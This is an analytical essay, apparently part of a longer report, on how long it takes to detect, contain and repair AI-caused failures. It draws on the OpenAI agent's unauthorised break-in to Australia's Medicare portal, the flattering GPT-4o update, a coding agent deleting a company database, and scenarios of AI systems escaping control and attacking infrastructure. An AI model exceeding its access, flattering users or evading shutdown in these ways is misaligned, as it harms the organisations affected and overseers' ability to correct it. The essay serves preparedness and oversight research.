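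### The television season that AI probably didn't delete

In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of the second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show. The claim came from unnamed sources (Gil, 2026, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*), who said the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to its server. The loss came five weeks before the premiere on 22 November, according to Prada (2026), in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season*.

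The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and found that a person had deleted the show and that a backup had failed. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that the investigation found no AI involvement. TV4 may prefer not to blame a supplier's technology, but its programme director gave this explanation under her own name, which is better evidence than an anonymous claim. The case probably doesn't belong in a list of AI failures.

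The raw footage survived, but editors had to cut every episode again, which would have taken just as long if an agent had caused the loss. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) cites Aftonbladet's figure of hundreds of days of lost work. If that means 300 working days, ten editors would need six weeks, too long for a premiere five weeks away. TV4 moved the launch to 2027. The delay was technical, since a working backup would probably have let TV4 keep the original date.

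### Three months to report a breach

On 19 June 2026, between about 4 and 5 a.m. Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending and was using it internally, without the usual safeguards on its public models. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then found a way to run commands on the Medicare portal without a password. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

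| Step | Length | Why it took so long |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | Up to 54 days | OpenAI found the breach only in a later review of old runs |
| From the record to OpenAI's email to Services Australia, which runs the portal | At least 29 days | OpenAI had not yet told anyone in Australia |
| From the email to someone reading it | 35.5 hours | Staff checked that inbox once a day and missed the email on the first day |
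| From reading it to confirming the flaw | About 4 days | A weekend passed, then staff ran technical checks |

Two organisations could act on the breach, but they learned of it at different times. OpenAI knew by 12 August at the latest and could then restrain its own agents. Only Services Australia could repair the portal, and it learned of the flaw on 11 September, 84 days after the breach. OpenAI had sent its warning to an address for tips from the public, although the agency has a 24-hour security centre. A phone call to that centre on 12 August would have alerted the agency a month earlier.

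The delay in the first 54 days was partly technical. OpenAI's review covered billions of training and evaluation runs. At one run a minute, a person would need more than 8,000 working years to check a billion, so software must have done most of the search. The delay over the next 29 days was institutional, as was the day and a half the email spent in the inbox. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute got the news nine days after the email arrived.

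The delay seems to have done little direct harm. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent read public and non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records, deleted anything or kept a way back in. A faster warning couldn't have undone the reading, which was over that morning. The warning mattered because anyone else who found the same flaw could have used it throughout the summer, and nobody could have known how long that harm time would be.

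In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises for both the unauthorised access and its handling of it. OpenAI also promised money for Australian cyber defences and a local response task force, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026). A local team could shorten the delays in the second and third rows of the table, but the longest delay would remain unless OpenAI also noticed such breaches sooner.

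### Replacing a hosted model

Sometimes the model itself is at fault rather than one agent's action. On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Users soon found that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. According to OpenAI's review the following month, late on Sunday staff changed the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version across the whole service, which took about 24 hours.

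OpenAI finished replacing the model about four days after the release ended. The product had hundreds of millions of users, but none of them had to install anything because the model ran on computers OpenAI controlled. OpenAI spread the last step over a full day to keep the service stable, much as Amazon's engineers did after their outage. It had missed an earlier chance to stop the update for institutional reasons. Some expert testers had thought the new model felt slightly off, but the other tests looked good, so OpenAI released it.

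Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams had argued for this kind of control in *Deployment Corrections* (2023). They adapted methods from computer security to AI models that turn out to be dangerous after release. A developer can block certain users, limit how often people use the model, remove a capability, forbid some uses or shut the model down. The paper advises developers to keep control of access, to have a team ready, and to agree with business customers in advance that they may make such corrections. It excludes open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because a developer can't enforce these restrictions on other people's copies.

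Developers have since adopted parts of this. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release and would invite some users to test models early. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stronger protections against models helping with weapons, including a procedure for updating its filters when someone finds a way around them. A California law passed in 2025 requires large developers to publish how they will respond to critical safety incidents and to report such incidents to the state within 15 days of discovery. OpenAI's 29 days in the Medicare breach would have been almost twice that limit, though the breach may not meet the law's definition of a critical safety incident.

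These measures also leave gaps. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was internal, so withdrawing a public model would not have stopped it. Customers can resist a replacement, too. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with its successor in ChatGPT in August 2025, but so many users objected that the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days.

### Open-weight models can't come back

A developer that finds a fault in an open-weight model can publish a corrected version and ask websites to take down the old one. These steps slow new downloads of the old version but don't affect existing copies. Meta had this problem in March 2023, when someone posted its LLaMA model on a public forum about a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. Meta asked websites to remove the files, but people had already copied them.

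The harm from uncorrected copies of a model depends on who is running them. Suppose 10,000 organisations use a model and 99% of them switch to the corrected version. If the model's fault was giving wrong drug doses, and all the organisations used it equally, the switch removes 99% of the harm. But if the fault was helping people make weapons, the 100 organisations that didn't switch may include the only one that would use the model for an attack, because someone planning an attack has a reason to keep the old version.

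One advantage of separate copies is that an organisation chooses when to update its own, whereas the flattering update reached ChatGPT's users whether they wanted it or not. The organisation can also keep using the version it has tested when a developer withdraws a hosted model. Central control is therefore another way that both damage and repair spread quickly. An ordinary fault in a model that most people use in good faith would be hard to repair faster than the four days the hosted model took, but an open-weight model with a dangerous capability has no comparable repair.

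### Does AI speed up repair as much as damage?

Repair usually includes several kinds of work, and AI may help with only some of them. Suppose a repair takes ten hours, four for diagnosis and six for getting permission, reaching the equipment and making the change. If AI makes diagnosis ten times faster, the four hours become 24 minutes, but the repair still takes 6.4 hours. Even instant diagnosis would leave six. Amdahl's law, from computer design, gives the general formula. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster, a repair that took R hours takes R × (1 − p + p/s) hours.

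Damage that is entirely digital may have no slow part like this, so all of it could happen ten times faster, as in the earlier example of the company waiting for a signature. The next table assumes the loss originally came after 12 hours and detection took one hour.

| | Harm time (H) | Detection time (D) | Response time (R) | Window (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 12 h | 1 h | 10 h | +1 h |
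| AI speeds up damage, detection and diagnosis | 1.2 h | 0.1 h | 6.4 h | −5.3 h |
| AI speeds up only detection and diagnosis | 12 h | 0.1 h | 6.4 h | +5.5 h |

In the second row, the responders could finish in time only if the other six hours of work shrank to 42 minutes. The third row applies to a harm that AI can't speed up, such as a hospital running out of generator fuel. In that case, AI helps the responders even though it speeds up less than half of their work.

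Faster diagnosis would have shortened some of the failures described earlier much more than others. Engineers at Rogers, the Canadian phone company, spent about 14 of the outage's nearly 24 hours finding the cause, so finding it ten times faster would have cut the outage to about 11 hours. In November 2025, Cloudflare took about three hours to stop the faulty file and six more minutes to restore most traffic. If those three hours were all diagnosis, a tenfold speedup would have cut the total to 24 minutes. CrowdStrike withdrew its file after 78 minutes, but recovery took nearly eleven days. A tenfold speedup would have saved at most 70 minutes of that time, though it might have spared some computers that had not yet received the file.

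These are upper limits because an AI system needs the same evidence an engineer does. At Rogers, an AI tool that depended on the failed network couldn't have read the router logs either.

Measurements from real incidents show smaller gains than tenfold. In *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (2024), James Bono, Justin Grana and Alec Xu found that adopting Microsoft's AI assistant for security teams was associated with a fall of about 30% in the average time to resolve a security incident, close to the 36% in the ten-hour example. All three worked for Microsoft, and the organisations that adopted the assistant may have been improving in other ways at the same time. Models in 2024 were much weaker than today's, so the current effect could be larger.

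Better models could also do some of the work that took up the other six hours. An agent could probably have matched PocketOS's payments, calendars and emails much faster than Crane did. But an agent needs wide access to make repairs, and wide access is what allowed the damage. Abdelwahab warns that an agent that has made a mistake tends to keep going and may make things worse. If the owner therefore has a person approve each step of the repair, some of the delay that the agent was meant to remove comes back.

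AI would have done even less to shorten the longest waits in these cases. Railway could restore the database in 30 minutes once the right person was involved, and OpenAI already had software that could search billions of runs. Faster diagnosis would not have shortened the month between knowing about a breach and writing to the victim. A company could let an agent send such warnings automatically, but some would be false alarms, and organisations like Services Australia would have more emails to check. Open-source maintainers already have this problem with reports of software flaws found by AI.

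### Which failures become public

Quick and complete recoveries rarely make the news. Crane's post about his lost data got more than 6.8 million views within days, but he might never have written it if Railway had restored the database on Friday afternoon.

Suppose agents delete 100 databases, and the owners recover 95 within an hour and the other five only after several days. If one quick recovery and four slow ones become public, 80% of the known cases are slow, compared with 5% of all cases. We therefore can't use PocketOS to estimate how long such a recovery usually takes. It is better evidence of which steps can go wrong, because the customer and the host both published accounts and largely agree on the times.

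Failures that nobody notices are also missing, and they may include the longest delays. Australia learned of the Medicare breach only because OpenAI searched its old records and reported what it found. A company that never searched would have nothing to disclose, so its record would look better than OpenAI's.

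## Whether friction gives time in a large loss of control over AI

After the Medicare breach, OpenAI could still restrain its own agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a large loss of control over AI as a case where one or more systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. No such case has occurred so far, so people who disagree about whether friction would give us time to respond have to argue from the history of other technologies, from what AI systems need to run, and from exercises in which officials act out a crisis.

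### The case that slow adoption leaves time

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known optimistic case in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, because a new method has little effect until somebody turns it into a product and organisations change how they work to use it. Electricity, for example, did little to raise measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign whole factories around it.

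Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a sepsis prediction tool from the medical software company Epic. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One sign it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting the doctor's own diagnosis. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to demand reliable performance in minor tasks before trusting a system with important ones. A badly behaved system would then fail early, when it could do little damage.

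The argument doesn't depend on AI systems staying weak. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, a hospital can refuse a model access just as easily when the model is highly capable.

For harm that gets through anyway, they recommend resilience, or measures that limit the damage whatever its cause. Against fraudulent emails, for instance, they would rely more on mail filters and browser warnings than on restricting the AI that writes the emails. They also want to avoid dependence on any single system, and accept that one agent controlling almost every consumer device might cause a catastrophic loss of data.

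### Attackers don't wait for adoption

Critics accept much of this about jobs but doubt that it makes AI safe. Even if most organisations are cautious, a few careless ones can give an AI system wide access. PocketOS's coding agent was able to delete the company's main database, although nobody had meant to allow that.

The journalist Derek Thompson thinks AI differs from earlier technologies because dangerous abilities can emerge that even its developers didn't expect. Extra time is of limited use to an institution that doesn't know what to prepare for. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, puts more weight on AI systems speeding up AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that faster research wouldn't remove the bottlenecks outside the laboratory.

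A 2026 reply to Thompson, written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, limits the slow-adoption argument to jobs, because an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Its argument about misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability.

Kapoor and Narayanan think defenders can end up with an advantage over attackers. For years, automated tools have been far better than unaided people at finding software flaws, and anyone could download them. Defenders used these tools well, partly because they had deeper access to their own systems. But Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early internet went through a painful period in which 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. They expect AI to put schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies at real risk. They think restricting access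 to the strongest models would gain a few months at most, so defenders need to use that time well.

Organisations also have to adopt defences. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that the American government is good at organising this, since it requires many agencies to pass laws, find money and work together. Slow institutions therefore add little to the harm time for misuse and a good deal to the response time. The same would probably be true if an AI system escaped control, since it wouldn't need a hospital's approval to damage the hospital's computers.

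### What an AI system would need to keep running

Another argument that people would have time is based on AI's dependence on hardware. AI models run on chips that use a great deal of electricity, and people maintain the power stations, deliver the fuel and make the spare parts. An AI system that disrupted the economy badly enough to overpower its human opponents might lose its own electricity within days or weeks. To manage without people, it would need factories and robots that could make more chips and robots. Getting those to work would require trial and error with real materials, which could take years.

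Sceptics reply that a system wouldn't need its own factories as long as people kept running theirs, perhaps without knowing whom they were working for. They add that it might survive a collapse in a much reduced form, on a few chips and solar panels, and have decades to rebuild. The first reply seems stronger because it requires much less of the system, while the second needs robots that can repair one another without any human supplier.

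Both sides could be right, because they often have different losses in mind. A permanent takeover might require years of construction, but an AI system could wipe hospitals' records with access it already has. The time needed for construction would then give people years to prevent the takeover but no extra time to save the records.

Companies may also do much of the construction before anything goes wrong. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, expect economic and strategic pressure to bring AI systems into more critical work with wider access. They think society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough resources and permissions to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. The trigger could be a system whose goals differ from those its developers intended,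 or an ordinary malfunction. Harm time starts with the failure, so it excludes the years people have already spent building data centres and robots.

### Containment and the damage it does

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) bases a plan for stopping AI on its physical needs. He lists five kinds of infrastructure that an AI system would need to operate globally: data centres, networks, robots, production and power. People can cut these off, but they also depend on most of them, so he grades the measures by how much disruption they would cause.

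| Class | Measures against an accident | Measures against an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 0: at most one data centre | Automatic kill switches, isolated environments, points where a person must approve | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using other AI systems against the threat |
| 1: serious restrictions on infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators, splitting up national networks | Cutting networks, denying computing power, international action |
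| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Shutdowns in several countries, disconnecting infrastructure across borders | Shutting down power and production |

In an accident, AI systems might react to one another faster than people can follow. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers for this, like the ones that halt trading on stock exchanges. Separating the systems should end the problem, and operators can reconnect them soon afterwards. A breaker can trip without approval, and a false alarm does little harm if the reset is quick. He also wants breakers to fail safe, so that if somebody compromises one, it disconnects the system.

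An adversarial system would try to keep people from regaining control. Gruetzemacher proposes that officials respond to it by escalating in steps, with approval from a higher level each time, and keep every measure in place until they have confirmed that the threat is gone. He accepts the slower decisions because a false alarm that triggered the most severe measures could be a disaster. A widespread shutdown would probably affect billions of people by disrupting supplies of food and water and access to medical care.

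Gruetzemacher thinks an incident too big to contain at one data centre would probably involve copies or agents in many places. Officials might therefore have to go from a mild measure to an extremely costly one, with few options in between.

Even a successful shutdown may leave copies of the system intact. If they start again when power and networks return, responders will face the same threat with less fuel and food in reserve. Gruetzemacher therefore insists on removing the threat before lifting containment, though he admits that this could be extremely difficult with an adversary. The surest method would be to replace the affected networks and computers or leave them off indefinitely.

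Containment also causes harm if it lasts too long. Suppose that cutting a country's networks would empty its food shops in ten days, because suppliers could no longer take orders or payments. If responders remove the threat in four days, they can reconnect with six days to spare. If they need three weeks, they have to choose between letting people go hungry and reconnecting a system they may not control. With a month's stock of food, they could finish removing the threat before they reconnect.

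Gruetzemacher also wants such stocks because officials are more likely to order a shutdown if they know people can survive it. A rough calculation supports him. Suppose a shutdown costs $100 billion a day and is certain to prevent a loss of $10 trillion if the threat is real. A three-day shutdown is worth ordering if the chance of a real threat is above 3%, but a thirty-day shutdown is worth ordering only if the chance is above 30%. Officials may spend days looking for the extra evidence, so a slow recovery can delay the decision to stop the damage.

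In practice, officials wouldn't know these chances. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that probability estimates for AI catastrophes have no sound basis, because there are no similar past events to count. Gruetzemacher suggests using a class of containment once the incident does about as much damage as the containment would. This rule avoids guessing at probabilities, but it means waiting for damage on that scale, which may be too late if the incident is still growing quickly.

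His framework leaves out detection and verification, so we can't use it to judge whether a response would arrive in time. He notes that some losses of control could happen faster than people can make decisions, and that officials might not quickly reach the high confidence that a Class 2 shutdown requires.

### Who would decide, and on what evidence?

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises that put people in this position. They took place at RAND, an American research organisation, with 50 participants in all, including 17 current or former government officials. The participants played the president's senior security advisers after a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. At first nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the scenario, the advisers learned that AI agents outside anyone's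 control had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

The uncertainty mattered because the best responses were incompatible. If China had attacked, participants wanted to act against it before it could move elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If AI agents had attacked, participants wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. They found some measures that made sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

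Participants also thought the government would be poor at shutting down particular machines, most of which belong to private companies. They weren't sure which infrastructure to disconnect first, or what else would stop working as a result. Officials without that knowledge might have to choose between shutting down far too much and far too little.

The week's delay was scripted, so these exercises don't show how long it would really take to find the cause. They are better evidence of which decisions would have to wait until someone found it.

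In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, another RAND team (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They warn that containment may not work if AI systems gain significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. Their advice to developers includes agreeing in advance how to escalate a problem and practising it regularly. Developers would then make some decisions before a failure, so those decisions wouldn't add to the response time.

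China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). This may make it easier for officials to act, but we can't tell from it how fast they could.

Stix and colleagues also want emergency plans that are easy to carry out, but much of their practical advice concerns what to do before an emergency. They would give an AI system only the tools and permissions its task requires, and check how a failure might spread to other systems. They rank losses of control by severity and by persistence, which is how hard it is to interrupt the harm. Persistence reflects the difficulty of stopping the harm better than the difficulty of repairing it. A loss of control that people could end in an hour by switching off the system would rank low on persistence even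 if the repairs took a year.

### Three cases with different answers

A friction shortens the response window if it delays detection and response more than it delays the harm. The next table applies this condition to three kinds of loss of control, using invented figures for how long friction delays detection, response and harm.

| | Added to harm time | Added to detection time | Added to response time | Change in window |
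|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital damage that needs on-site repair | 0 | 0 | 75 hours | −75 hours |
| Physical build-up that a quick shutdown can stop | 18 months | 3 months | 1 month | +14 months |
| Dependence that grows over decades | 20 years | 15 years | 14 years | −9 years |

Suppose an AI system disables the controllers at 5,000 water pumping stations at once, and each town has two days of water in its tanks. The country has 200 repair crews working in shifts around the clock, with 25 stations each. Every repair takes one hour of work, plus three hours of driving and getting through locked gates. The last towns get water again after 100 hours, about two days after their tanks run dry. Without the driving and the gates, the crews would finish in 25 hours, with almost a day to spare. This friction gives the towns no extra time because it slows the crews but not the attack, which comes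 over the network. Towns that can still run their pumps by hand can wait for a crew without running dry.

Friction helps most in the second case. A system can't do without people until it has its own power plant and chip factory. Without friction, construction would take six months, inspectors would notice after two, and officials could cut off the power at once, four months before the system became independent. Permits and scarce equipment stretch construction to 24 months. Even if inspectors take three months longer to notice and a court takes a month to approve the shutdown, officials have 18 months to spare.

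This advantage disappears if the construction looks like an ordinary commercial project. If the inspectors notice nothing until month 23, the court's approval comes just as the system becomes independent. Officials then have no time to spare, compared with four months without any friction. The shutdown may also take longer if a nearby city has come to rely on the same power plant.

Gruetzemacher calls the third case "slow capture". Over many years, people come to depend on AI, lose the skills to manage without it, and oversee it less effectively. Kulveit and colleagues called this gradual disempowerment in 2025. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* also predicts that loss of control will come gradually rather than all at once. Dependence needn't be a disaster, because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out, people who delegate decisions may still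 be able to take them back or replace the system. The danger is that they lose every realistic way of doing so.

A gradual process may leave less time than it seems to. Suppose a country has 1,000 engineers who can run its power grid without AI. Each year 5% of them leave and nobody replaces them. In year 20 the grid company will remove the last manual controls, after which no number of engineers could take over. Each engineer can train one newcomer in seven years, so one round of training doubles their number, ignoring departures in the meantime.

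If the country decides in year 10 to rebuild its workforce, it still has about 600 engineers. One round of training is enough, and the workforce is ready in year 17, with three years to spare. If the country decides in year 15, it has only about 460 engineers, so it needs two rounds and the workforce isn't ready until year 29. Deciding five years later delays the recovery by twelve years, because engineers who could have trained others left in the meantime.

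Slow adoption can help here. If only 2.5% of the engineers leave each year, the controls might not be removed until year 40. People might notice the problem at the same stage of decline as before, which would now be year 30. Two rounds of training would then finish four years too late instead of nine. But the institutions that are slow to adopt AI may also be slow to approve budgets and set up courses. If this doubles the training time to 28 years, the training would finish 18 years too late, which is nine years later than with no friction, as shown in the table.

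The country could avoid all this by keeping the manual controls and continuing to train a few newcomers every year. That isn't difficult, but it will look more like a waste of money each year the AI runs the grid well.

### Why past outages may be a poor guide

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, because further research might show that the true risk is zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements settled the question. Critics think the risk is more like that of nuclear war, because it depends on many decisions people haven't made yet. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* cautions both sides that evidence for one step towards a catastrophe isn't evidence for all of them. For example, if an AI system caused severe disruption, that wouldn't show that people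 could never recover.

Repair times from ordinary outages could be shorter or longer than those in a large loss of control over AI. They may be shorter because companies in trouble usually get help from others that are still working. Maersk was able to hire consultants after its computers failed in 2017, but far fewer would be available if every large company needed them in the same week. They may be longer because governments can suspend rules in an emergency. Officials could waive a permit or a purchasing procedure within hours, although driving to a remote substation would still take just as long.

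Accidents also hit targets more or less at random, while an adversary could choose the ones that take longest to repair. Suppose that a power company can replace 95% of its devices in a day but has to wait 30 days for the other 5%. A random failure takes about two and a half days to repair on average. An adversary that attacked only the slow 5% would cause a 30-day wait every time, about twelve times the average in the company's repair records. The company can still use those records to decide which spares to buy first. If it kept enough spares for the slow 5%, every repair would take about a day.
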